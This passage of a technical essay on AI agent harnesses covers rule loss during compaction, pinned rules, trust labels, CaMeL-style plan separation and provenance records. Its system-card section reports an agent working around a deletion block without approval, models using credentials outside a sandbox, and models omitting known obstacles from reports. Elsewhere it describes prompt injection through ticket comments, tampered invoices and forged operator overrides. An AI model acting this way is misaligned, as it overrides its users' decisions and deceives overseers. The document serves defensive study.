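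These results are compatible with Chen's, because a lost rule does harm only if three things happen:

P(harm) = P(lost) × P(relevant again, if lost) × P(broken, if lost and relevant).

Wang and colleagues mainly measured the first factor. Chen set the second to 1 by always making the forbidden request, and measured the other two together. In Salle and colleagues' coding sessions, the factors were about 19%, 50% and 29%, which multiply to just under 3% of all constraints. Some of those violations would have happened anyway, because agents also broke preserved constraints.

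A low average matters little if the lost rule is the one that protects an inbox. In Yue's case, the second factor was close to 1 because the instruction was relevant to almost every step the agent took after compaction.

### A saved copy of the history

To guard against losing information, Salle and colleagues had the harness save the full history to a file before summarising it and include the file's location in the summary. On the research papers, having the file made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

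The comparison covers task scores, so it doesn't show whether the file helped agents follow rules. Salle and colleagues also don't report how often the agents opened the file. An agent probably has little reason to open it, because a summary that has lost a rule contains no sign that anything is missing. Models are poor at noticing unmarked gaps, and the search agents described earlier seldom reopened old pages even when they could. For a saved history to help, the summary would have to point to what it left out, or the harness would have to look up the relevant part.

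### Pinning rules outside the summary

Pinning requires no lookup. The harness stores the rules separately and adds them to the context, word for word, after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Agents still completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

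Yue's agent did something similar after the incident, when it wrote her instruction into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says that the contents of this file effectively survive compaction. That depends on the harness reloading the file after each compaction. In Chen's tests, rules from a memory entry were nearly as vulnerable as those in a user's message, because the harness summarised both.

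The harness has to identify a rule before pinning it. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attaches to the summary. Over 90% of the constraints in ConPact survived this way in all three kinds of session. The researchers also asked a model to choose between an action that followed the constraint and one that broke it. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction (guessing would score 50%) and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

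The extractor reads only the user's messages and the preceding assistant message, which it uses to work out what phrases like "do that" refer to. This stops a web page from adding rules, but the extractor also misses a company policy that the agent has read in a document. It also skips instructions that apply only to the current task. Yue's instruction might be one of these, since it concerned a single inbox. The inbox experiment didn't test the extractor.

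Rules can also go out of date. Once a user has reviewed the suggestions and told the agent to go ahead, "don't act until I tell you to" no longer applies. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds new constraints and leaves out duplicates, but they describe no step for removing constraints the user has withdrawn. The agent would then have both the old rule and the newer permission, and could follow the wrong one.

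Finally, a pinned rule is still text that the model has to weigh against other text. When Chen added a recent message, supposedly from the operator, that cancelled the pinned rules, agents broke them in 17% of runs. Adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rules lowered this only to 10%. The model can't reliably tell a real update from a false one if both are text in its context, so Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for their instructions, one that text in the context can't imitate.

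## Keeping source and trust labels outside the model

A harness can keep a label for each observation outside the context, as Chen recommends for operators' instructions. The model can't alter these labels, and the harness checks them before it carries out an action.

### Labels for the payments example

A useful label has five fields: the source, the version, the time of reading, the coverage and a trust level. Suppose the agent queried the database at 09:20 and opened the ticket at 09:30. The company uses three trust levels: high for messages from the user and the developer, medium for systems that only the company's own programs can write to, and low for text that unknown people may have written.

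| Observation | Source | Version | Read at | Coverage | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request to put things right | User, through the chat window | Message 2 | 11:30 | Complete | High |
| Log lines | Payment service's log | Lines 1 to 400 | 09:00 | Events up to 08:58 | Medium |
| Failed payments | Payments database | Snapshot 7,015 | 09:20 | 100 of 2,340 rows | Medium |
| Ticket and comments | Ticket system, authors unknown | Revision 12 | 09:30 | Complete | Low |

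These labels don't depend on the model. The harness ran the tools, so it has their names and the times they ran. The tools return versions and coverage, and an administrator sets the trust level of each source once.

When the agent computes a value *z* from two labelled values *x* and *y*, the harness combines their labels:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

trust(*z*) = min(trust(*x*), trust(*y*))

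So the new value gets all of its inputs' sources and the lowest of their trust levels. A harness can treat the other fields just as cautiously by keeping the earliest reading time and marking the result as partial if any input was partial. The sum of the 100 amounts then has medium trust, a reading time of 09:20 and coverage of 100 of 2,340 payments. A refund plan based on the rows and the ticket comment has both sources and low trust, however the agent words it.

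Computer scientists call this information-flow control, and Dorothy Denning described its basic form in 1976. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM agents and also uses labels to protect secrets. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document, and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text that draws on both. Authorship labels instead include everyone from both groups. If the same two groups could write to the documents, any of the four people may have influenced the combined text.

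### The check before a refund

At 11:32 the agent requests a refund of 40 for payment 88,302 and gives the ticket comment as the approval. Before running the refund tool, the harness applies the company's rules:

| Part of the request | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment number and amount | Must match a row from the payments database | Passes |
| Status of the payment | Must still be "failed" in a fresh read | Passes |
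| Approval | Must come from the finance system | Fails, because its only source is the ticket |

The harness rejects the request and returns the rule that failed. The agent then searches the finance system, finds a record approving refunds for failed payments under 200, and repeats the request with that record as the approval. The second request passes every rule. An ordinary program makes the comparisons, so a more persuasive comment would not have changed the first result.

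Rules can also check whether the agent's data is complete. If the agent tries to close the ticket after 100 refunds, the harness can block it because the agent's list contains only 100 of 2,340 payments.

### Why a model's output is hard to label

The harness caught the bad approval because the agent passed it as a separate value. If the refund tool had no approval field, every value in the request would match the database, even if the model had decided to pay only because of the comment. A match also doesn't prove where a value came from. If the ticket also contains the number 88,302, the harness receives the same digits whether the model copied them from the ticket or the database.

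In an ordinary program, each instruction names its inputs, so a harness can follow data from step to step. But a model's output may depend on any token in its context. The role probes described earlier measure how a model represents a piece of text, so they don't show which pieces affected its answer.

The safe response is to give the whole output the lowest trust level of anything in the context. In the payments example, everything the agent writes after 09:30 has low trust, including the refunds its user wants. This lasts as long as the ticket stays in the context, so a single untrusted comment can block useful work for the rest of the session.

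Some researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for the messages that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes softer labels that measure how much information an output carries about each input. Such estimates could unblock many harmless actions, but they give up the guarantee that makes labels attractive.

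The alternative is to limit what each model call reads. If the model that chooses the actions never receives the ticket, the ticket can't lower the trust of its choices.

### Separating the plan from the reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two models for this, an idea that Simon Willison had published in 2023. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe how the work is divided. For the refunds, it would go roughly as follows:

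1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no tool results. It writes a short program that fetches the failed payments, looks up the approval in the finance system and refunds each payment that the approval covers.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs these steps. If a step involves free text, such as finding a payment number in a ticket, a second model reads the text. This quarantined model has no tools and can't change the program.
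3. The interpreter tags the output of every function with its sources and its permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these tags with the rules for that tool.

A sentence in the ticket telling the agent to refund everyone can't add a step, because the planning model finishes before anyone opens the ticket, but it can still affect the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which a quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address correctly keeps its untrusted label, but the check passes because the rule covers only the subject and body of the outgoing message.

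Untrusted data can also determine which of the program's existing steps run. For example, a program might refund a customer if the ticket reports a charge and send an apology if it doesn't, so whoever writes the ticket decides which happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this "branch steering" and doesn't count it as a breach, because the trusted plan allowed both outcomes.

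Tracking every value requires a simple programming language. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL's planner can use only part of Python, can't define its own functions, and needs a special interpreter. The bigger restriction is that the planner has to foresee every case, because it can't read the ticket and revise the program if the ticket describes a problem the program doesn't handle.

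FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. Its planner works step by step, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. It can also open the variable, but this lowers the trust level of the whole context from then on.

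The planner can limit the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form. For example, it could ask whether a ticket reports a charge without an order and accept only yes or no. A ticket with false information might produce the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction. FIDES records the form in the answer's label, so a company can allow actions that depend on one untrusted yes or no while blocking those that depend on untrusted text.

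### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They compared it with an ordinary agent, which labels its whole context with the lowest trust present. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o without attacks. The last column is the unweighted average of the four task categories.

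| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Checks halved the ordinary agent's average but lowered FIDES's by only about 11 points. FIDES had already lost 24 points before any check ran, largely because GPT-4o handled the variables badly, for example by confusing their names or not querying them when it should have. A stronger model, o1, reduced that loss to 6 points, so better models can recover much of what is lost by working with hidden data.

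Task failures caused by the checks themselves are harder to avoid, because many tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text. Several banking tasks, for example, ask it to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file lowers the context's trust level, so the harness blocks the payment those instructions require. Costa and colleagues regard such failures as intended.

In return, the checks stopped every attack. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 planted instructions, and FIDES without checks carried out 21. With checks, the benchmark still counted a few successes, but the researchers inspected them by hand and judged that none was a real breach. This result is partly due to the setup, because the researchers labelled as untrusted every kind of field that the benchmark's attacks used, so no attack could come from a mislabelled source. A company has to assign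 its labels without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put the loss in task completion from designs like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because an agent without checks completes more tasks partly by taking risky actions without asking, whereas many real products ask a person to approve each one. They therefore counted how many tasks each design could finish without any approvals. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks. Adding labels, so that the agent had to ask only when a check failed, raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

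The study's own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It shows the planner the rules and labels in advance, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This can be dangerous. In the payments example, a user who endorses the ticket because the complaint is real also endorses the comment about finance, unless the harness labels the two separately. The study involved no real users and assumed that a person would approve the blocked actions in every successful run.

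Label checks reduced task completion more in SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang propose. SPA fixes a complete plan before any tool runs, as CaMeL does, and checks the labels through the whole plan in advance. With a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, it completed 53.0% of the AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. The checks rejected about 53% of all runs. SPA is stricter than FIDES in two ways. It tracks the effect of decisions, so any step inside a loop over untrusted data becomes untrusted itself, and it doesn't let the planner revise a rejected plan.

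In exchange, the label checks prevented only four of 949 attacks, because the fixed plan had already defeated the rest. The attacks consisted of planted instructions, which a fixed plan handles well. Label checks matter more when an attacker changes a value that a correct plan will use, such as an account number, and the test included few such attacks.

Some of the loss depends on the design. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, which lets a model that has read untrusted text still call tools if the labels permit each call. ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with the rules enforced, and about 15% more without them.

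There is less evidence on how much time and how many tokens this approach takes. Costa and colleagues write that calls to the quarantined model add turns, delay and tokens, but they had not tried to make FIDES efficient. In a separate test on simulated websites, Prudentia needed about as many turns as an ordinary agent, but the tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent never had to open untrusted text.

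### Labels that outlast a session

Girrens and Wang give an example in which tampered data does no harm until a later task. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and save the details, but an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay it. The agent follows a correct plan but uses the saved account number, so it sends the money to the attacker.

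FIDES would not carry the warning over to Tuesday because, according to *MemLineage* (2026), its labels last for a single run. *MemLineage* attaches labels to the stored notes instead. It also warns that an attacker who can write to the store could change the labels if they lack cryptographic protection.

SPA saves each result with its label and shows later planners only a description, such as "an Acme invoice exists." When the plan runs, SPA retrieves the invoice's account number, which is still labeled untrusted, so the payment tool rejects it. On a version of AgentDojo with several requests per task, hiding the stored values from the planner lowered the share of tasks SPA completed without label checks from 65.9% to 62.5%. Adding the label checks lowered it further, to 35.3%.

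A genuine Acme invoice would fail the same check, since its account number also comes from an outside document. The company could solve this by taking account numbers from a list of verified supplier accounts and using the invoice only to determine which supplier to pay.

Lasting labels would also limit the damage from compaction. In SPA, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. By the same rule, a summary stating that finance has approved the refunds would keep the ticket as its source. But a single summary of the whole session would be trusted only as much as the least trusted item in it, so the user's requests would become untrusted too. To avoid this, a harness would have to summarise each source separately and keep the user's messages word for word, as it does with pinned rules.

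### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records both the sources of a value and the steps that led to it, while a label lists only the sources. The World Wide Web Consortium published a general model for such graphs, PROV, in 2013. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence tracing in LLM agents, builds on PROV.

PROV has three kinds of node: entities, such as a file or a tool result; activities, such as a tool call; and agents, the people or programs responsible. Typed links connect them. Part of the graph for the payments example would be:

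| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Log reader call at 09:00 | Payment service's log |
| Generation | Log lines | Log reader call at 09:00 |
| Derivation | Remark that release 41 caused the errors | Log lines |
| Derivation | Request at 11:31 to roll back the release | Remark that release 41 caused the errors |
| Revision | Release 42 | Release 41 |

Each link points back to what came before. If the harness finds that the log lines are stale, it can follow the links in reverse to the remark and then to the rollback request. It can then hold the request until the agent has read the log again. Concord repairs only tool results, so it would leave the remark unchanged.

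The graph's link between the remark about release 41 and the log lines also shows that the remark is an unconfirmed guess, which the trust label doesn't show. The remark has medium trust because the model wrote it before opening the ticket, and that level means only that no untrusted text could have influenced it.

### What current systems record

A harness can log the call that read the file and the lines it returned. It can't log the derivations in the same way, because it has no direct evidence of which lines the model used. Wang and colleagues distinguish nine relations by how a system can establish them:

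| Relations | Question | How to establish them |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | What did a step read, produce or replace? | Mostly from the harness's log |
| Derive | Is this content a reworked form of that content? | By comparing the two |
| Trigger, depend on | Would the step have happened, or gone differently, without this? | Usually by rerunning the step with something removed |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | Does the evidence justify the claim, conflict with it or make it unusable? | By having a person or model judge the contents |

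The information that influences an agent's action may differ from the information that supports it. For example, the ticket comment may trigger a refund without justifying it, while the record in the finance system justifies the refund even if the agent never opened it. The survey treats an agent's own stated reasons as the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or may act on a note without mentioning it.

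More detailed logging doesn't solve this. A log of every step shows that the agent opened the ticket and later paid, and logging every token only makes that record longer. To find out whether the comment mattered, someone has to run the agent again without it, preferably several times, and see whether it still pays. Wang and colleagues therefore advise builders who want auditable agents to spend their budget on the ability to replay runs and on people who judge evidence by agreed rules.

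The survey covers 71 works and finds that most systems keep only partial records. Tools that check claims against evidence mostly cover retrieved documents and final answers, not tool calls or memory. CaMeL and FIDES track what flows into a tool call, but such systems often don't record which evidence supports which claim. All the surveyed memory systems store and retrieve notes, but none fully handles conflicts between notes or checks them against their evidence. None of the 25 benchmark entries tests the whole chain from source to action. The observability and provenance systems also have no reported protection against someone altering the records later, which matters if an auditor can't trust the company that keeps them.

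The researchers selected papers by starting from 15 works and following citations, so they may have missed systems outside that network. They also coded the works themselves, without an independent second coder, and 17 of the works had not been peer reviewed.

### True labels on false content

Every field in a label can be correct even when the content it describes is wrong. Suppose a bank has already reversed a charge, but the payments database hasn't recorded the reversal. An agent that has just read the database has a row correctly labeled as trusted and fresh, but if it issues a refund based on that row, the customer is paid twice.

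*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) criticizes CaMeL and FIDES for checking where data came from but not whether a value is correct. Relying on the source alone also rejects true information from an untrusted source. The paper proposes accepting a value when enough independent sources agree on it. It measures independence by how many separately controlled systems an attacker would have to corrupt to falsify all the evidence. If a support worker copies the ticket comment saying that finance has approved the refunds into an email and a chat message, the three statements count as one source because they all depend on the same ticket. A matching entry in the finance system would count as a second source.

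Labels don't catch the model's own mistakes either, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge. In one banking task in the FIDES experiments, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions. Without opening them, the model judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was high, and changed the password. The harness allowed the change because the model had read only trusted data, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

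### Faults in the harness

All these guarantees hold only if the harness works and is configured correctly. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's protection depends on correct and complete rules for each tool. Unlabelled tools are also a problem. *CaMeLoT*, which checks a plan before CaMeL runs it, treats any value of unclear origin as untrusted. *APPA* (2026) instead lets such values pass through intermediate steps with an incomplete label, to avoid blocking work too early.

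Even with good rules, ordinary programming errors can put a label on the wrong text. An agent may run two tools at once, and some harnesses match results to calls in the order the calls started. If the log call started first but the ticket arrives first, such a harness would give the ticket's text the log's medium trust. Joshi describes the underlying matching error and a related one, in which a retried reply reuses an old identifier and one call ends up with two results.

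Joshi wrote a checklist of 30 requirements for harnesses and applied it to Crewroom, a harness that he had built himself. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and he left five untested. Several of them bear directly on labels:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Every tool call ends exactly once, with one matching result | Held |
| The harness logs actions with side effects before running them | Held |
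| Standing permissions are out of the model's reach | Held |
| The harness marks outside text as data | Did not hold |
| Everything the prompt states about the session is true | Did not hold |
| Rules that refuse an action take priority over rules that allow it | Did not hold |
| After a summary, rules come back from their original source | Not tested |

An item failed if any tested part of it failed, so the 14 failures include requirements that Crewroom mostly met. But Joshi judged his own work without a second rater, and most of the recorded tests used scripted replies instead of a real model. The checklist also grew out of failures he had encountered while building Crewroom, so the proportions are weak evidence about other harnesses. Still, Joshi had written down what his harness should guarantee and found it breaking many of those guarantees.

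## Would a better model make the outside record unnecessary?

Much of the machinery described so far exists because current models make mistakes. It takes work to build and maintain, and later models may make fewer mistakes, so a developer could reasonably ask whether to wait for a better model instead.

### The argument in five steps

The case for keeping a record outside the model runs as follows:

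1. A model acts only on what it learned in training and the text in its context.
2. That text often doesn't settle whether a result is current, complete or from a source with authority.
3. Something outside the model therefore has to supply those facts.
4. Present models use such facts unreliably even when they have them.
5. The harness should therefore check costly actions itself, instead of only adding a warning to the context.

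A short calculation shows why the need for outside facts holds for any model. In the payments example, the agent has to decide at 11:30 whether to roll back the release. Suppose a colleague has already deployed a fix on a fraction π of such mornings, and the context is the same whether or not there was a fix. If the model rolls back with probability *q*, it makes a mistake on a fraction

π*q* + (1 − π)(1 − *q*)

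of mornings. When π is 0.5, this is one half whatever the model does. When π is 0.3, the lowest possible error rate is 30%, which the model reaches by rolling back every time. A better model may estimate π more accurately, but it can't get below the smaller of π and 1 − π. A weak model that reads the log again can.

The harness doesn't have to supply the facts unprompted, because the model can call the log reader itself. A better model could take over fetching them, but some facts would still be lost unless a program recorded them at the time. For example, the settings file at 11:30 doesn't show which version the agent read at 09:00. The model also can't establish from text alone which messages arrived through the user's chat window, since other text can imitate a user.

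Whether the harness should also enforce its checks depends on how good the model is. Let *p* be the probability that an intended action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *r* the probability that a warning makes the model stop in time. With a warning alone, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Suppose an enforced check stops a fraction *d* of the remaining wrong actions but also blocks a fraction *b* of the right ones, at a cost of *k* each. If running the check costs almost nothing, it is worthwhile when

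*p*(1 − *r*)*dL* > (1 − *p*)*bk*.

The figures below are invented. In them, 10% of intended actions are wrong, and the check stops 90% of the wrong actions that reach it. The check also blocks 5% of the right actions. Each right action blocked costs $5, which comes to about $0.23 per action in every row.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Saved per action if the model heeds 65% of warnings | Saved per action if it heeds 99% |
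|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply that the user will read | $5 | $0.16 | Under $0.01 |
| Refund one payment | $40 | $1.26 | $0.04 |
| Roll back a release | $2,000 | $63.00 | $1.80 |

Whichever model the agent uses, the rollback is worth checking and the draft isn't. If each mistake affects only one refund, a refund is worth checking only when the agent uses the weaker model. But if the agent wrongly believes that finance has approved the refunds, it makes the same mistake on all 2,340 payments and loses $93,600. The approval is therefore worth checking even when a single amount isn't.

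### Do newer models check more before they act?

The most direct evidence comes from system cards, developers' published reports on their tests of new models. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a test in which a teammate supplies a faulty command for an unfamiliar tool and asks for something similar. The model should read the documentation before it runs anything that might change the system. Opus 5 came close to the maximum score and beat every earlier Claude model.

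In another test on the card, a computing job keeps failing, and confusing evidence points towards a healthy machine. A hasty agent would take that machine out of service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion on every problem. However, the right decision was always to leave the machine alone, so a model that never acted would also have got full marks. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 outscored Mythos 5 on this test because it was more hesitant, not more thorough.

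These habits don't appear in every case. In Kadu and colleagues' simulated office, Opus 5 rechecked the insurance policy on its own but not the details of the clinic session.

Anthropic also reports a case from its analysis of Opus 5, which mostly used an early version of the model. An agent tried to delete rows from a live database table, and a policy block stopped it. In its reasoning, the agent considered working around the block or handing the operation to the user. It then used the workaround without asking. A tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had approved the deletion, although the transcript contains no approval. This is one example from sessions that monitoring had already flagged, and the translation may be wrong. Even so, a program comparing the deletion with a list of the user's messages would have found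 no approval. The block also failed as enforcement because it left another route to the deletion open.

Newer models have become much better at staying within limits. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine an agent. Most of the tasks could not be completed without escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 still did so in more than 50 scenarios, though few users would give an agent so many tasks that require a breach.

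Mythos 5.2 and its sister model were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might check carefully because it suspects a test, and check less carefully in real use.

Progress on prompt injection has been uneven. In May 2026, Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 until it added safeguards outside the model. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external benchmark but still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but says the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

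A model can also find a problem and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. In the payments example, such an agent might learn that 2,240 payments remain and still report the job finished.

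Most of these results come from companies testing their own models. They suggest that newer models verify more, but give a developer little basis for predicting whether a model will verify in an untested task.

### The case for leaving more to the model

Some developers think harnesses already do too much. Schmid, in *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*, applies Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" to harnesses, the argument that general methods backed by computation beat hand-coded human knowledge. He notes that Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, rebuilt its harness five times in six months to remove rigid assumptions. Miessler (2026), in *The Answer to the Harness Question*, quotes the investor Martin Casado, who gives "the less harness, the better" as one of three views he wavers between.

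Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) offers some evidence for this approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's harness cleared the window and restarted the agent. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and the restarts became "dead weight". On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% when it received complete tool results and 61.6% when it could write code to filter them.

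Newer models also seem better at choosing what to keep. With compaction on BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The later models are stronger in other ways too, so better summaries don't explain the whole gain. BrowseComp scores don't show whether a summary would have kept an instruction such as Yue's.

The same guide recommends keeping some controls, such as requiring the user's confirmation for hard-to-reverse actions and having editing tools refuse to overwrite a file that has changed since the model last read it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores a complete log of each session outside the context window, because nobody can predict which details a later step will need. The service also keeps passwords and access tokens out of reach of the code that Claude writes and runs. Giving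 Claude a token with narrow permissions would be simpler, but that relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with the token, and the assumption gets weaker as Claude improves.

Anthropic removed the parts that had compensated for a weakness in one model and kept the parts that store facts or limit permissions. Miessler makes a related distinction between the parts of a harness that convey what the user wants and those that tell the model how to do it, and leaves execution to the model. A file's version number fits neither category, but a model can't work it out by thinking harder, just as it can't work out what the user wants that way.

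Osmani takes a middle position in *Agent Harness Engineering*. He would add a constraint only after a real failure and remove it only when a capable model has made it redundant. This suits minor mistakes, such as an agent commenting out a failing test, but works much less well for something like deleting a customer database, where the first failure does too much damage.

Finding out which parts are redundant takes care. An engineer at Anthropic who built a harness for writing whole applications first tried cutting it back drastically. The results got worse, and it became hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.

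### Objections to an outside record

A capable agent might not need an outside record, because it could look things up again before acting. Research on self-checking gives this view some support. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) introduces BLACKSWAN, a procedure that runs before any action that would change something and tries to refute that action. If the refutation succeeds, the procedure withholds the action, and the agent uses the evidence against it to draft another. The paper concludes that agents have an "underused capacity" to recognise and correct their own wrong actions.

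But BLACKSWAN makes the agent look every time, which is a kind of enforcement, even though the model does the judging. Looking again also can't replace a conditional write or reveal who wrote the ticket comment.

Training could make checking a habit, as it did for Cheng and colleagues' five small models, and Opus 5's results suggest that large models can learn it too. In the formula above, training raises *r* and probably lowers *p*, so fewer actions need an enforced check, but it doesn't supply a missing version number. Most companies that build agents also can't retrain the model they use, and the next release may be worse in some respect, as Opus 4.8 was with prompt injection.

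Offices function even though people forget, rely on old news and believe forged memos. People have some advantages over a model, such as knowing how much of the morning has passed and recognising a colleague's voice. But organisations still don't rely on memory and good sense alone. Banks require a second signature on large payments however experienced the first clerk is, and nurses check a patient's wristband even when they recognise the face. The comparison therefore supports keeping outside records and reserving strict checks for serious actions. An agent may need these more than a clerk does, because it can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

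The harness itself can be wrong, as Joshi's checklist showed. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) examines a session in which an agent was repairing SymPy, a mathematics library. The harness gave a file a new version number whenever the agent read it, even if nobody had changed it. When the agent read one unchanged file, the harness marked five other tool results as out of date. The paper doesn't estimate how common this is. In Anthropic's hosted service, engineers at first couldn't tell a harness bug from a lost network message or a crashed container, because all three looked the same from outside.

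Such a bug affects every session until someone finds it, which is a serious drawback. But ordinary code usually fails the same way each time, so engineers can reproduce the fault and fix it for all later sessions. In the SymPy case, comparing the file's contents before raising the version number would have prevented the false alarm, which at worst would have caused some needless rereading. For an action with serious consequences, it makes sense to design the check so that a fault is more likely to block the action than to let it through.

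Strict checks can cost money and block useful work, to widely varying degrees. *VReAct* (2026) proposes a minimal set of checks that take a few hundred lines of ordinary code and no model calls. In a pilot study, they mainly made agents stop for a stated reason, and improved their accuracy to a lesser extent. They worked even with a model of about 8 billion parameters that could barely do the tasks. *VReAct* goes too far in arguing that, if this result holds, every agent should have such checks because they are free to run and don't depend on the model's ability. The pilot covered only short tasks of one type and models of one size, and a check that uses no tokens can still block the right action, as the label checks in the FIDES experiments often did.

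Having another model do the checking is far more expensive. The engineer at Anthropic used separate agents to plan, write and test an application, at over 20 times the cost of a single agent. The single agent produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the separate agents produced a playable one. The testing agent needed several rounds of tuning, because at first it would find real faults and then justify approving the work anyway. Checks of this kind are also the most likely to become obsolete. With Opus 4.6, the tester was no longer needed for tasks the model handled reliably alone, though it still helped with harder ones.

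Agents also ignore records they could consult, and saving the full history before compaction barely improved their scores. This is a good reason not to rely on records that the model has to choose to open. It doesn't apply to a record that the harness checks before a refund, because that check runs whether or not the model opens the record.

### When to warn and when to enforce

The model still decides whether to act on a warning. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a third of the runs ended in a wrong answer even after an alert that a file had changed. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows separate tests for respecting warnings and for respecting automatic review. A developer who relies on warnings needs a test like the first for the model and tools they use.

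Enforcement makes sense when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo and a program can test the relevant condition. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies programs that inspect an action and the current state, then allow or refuse the action before it runs. According to the paper, this is better than checking afterwards because a later test can miss the damaged part, and a person can't review every step of a fast agent. Such a program can confirm that an edit matches exactly one place in a file, but not that the edit is a good idea.

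For the payments agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Action | What the harness does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about the service | Adds the age of the log reading | The user can question or correct the answer |
| Draft a reply to a customer | Nothing more | The user reads the draft before sending it |
| Change the shared settings | Saves only if the version is unchanged | One comparison protects a colleague's work |
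| Roll back a release | Requires a fresh log reading and an unchanged release number | A mistake could stop payments for hours |
| Issue refunds | Requires an approval from the finance system and a fresh payment status | One false belief could affect 2,340 payments |
| Close the ticket | Compares the number of refunds with the total | A program can count reliably |
| Email all the affected customers | Asks the user to confirm | Nobody can recall the emails, and no simple rule can judge the wording |

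Asking the user for approval works only if it is rare, because users who must approve every step soon stop reading the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a second Claude model judges whether a command is safe. Anthropic recommends this mode only for tasks where the user trusts the general direction, and would keep dedicated controls for some high-stakes actions.

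As models improve, a team can use its own logs to decide which checks to relax. If *n* independent actions reached a check and none turned out to be wrong, the true rate of wrong actions is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With the invented figures above, about 480 faultless refunds would be enough to drop the check on individual amounts. Rollbacks would take about 24,000, and few teams will ever roll back that many releases. The finance approval has a similar problem, because each approval covers thousands of payments but counts as only one trial.
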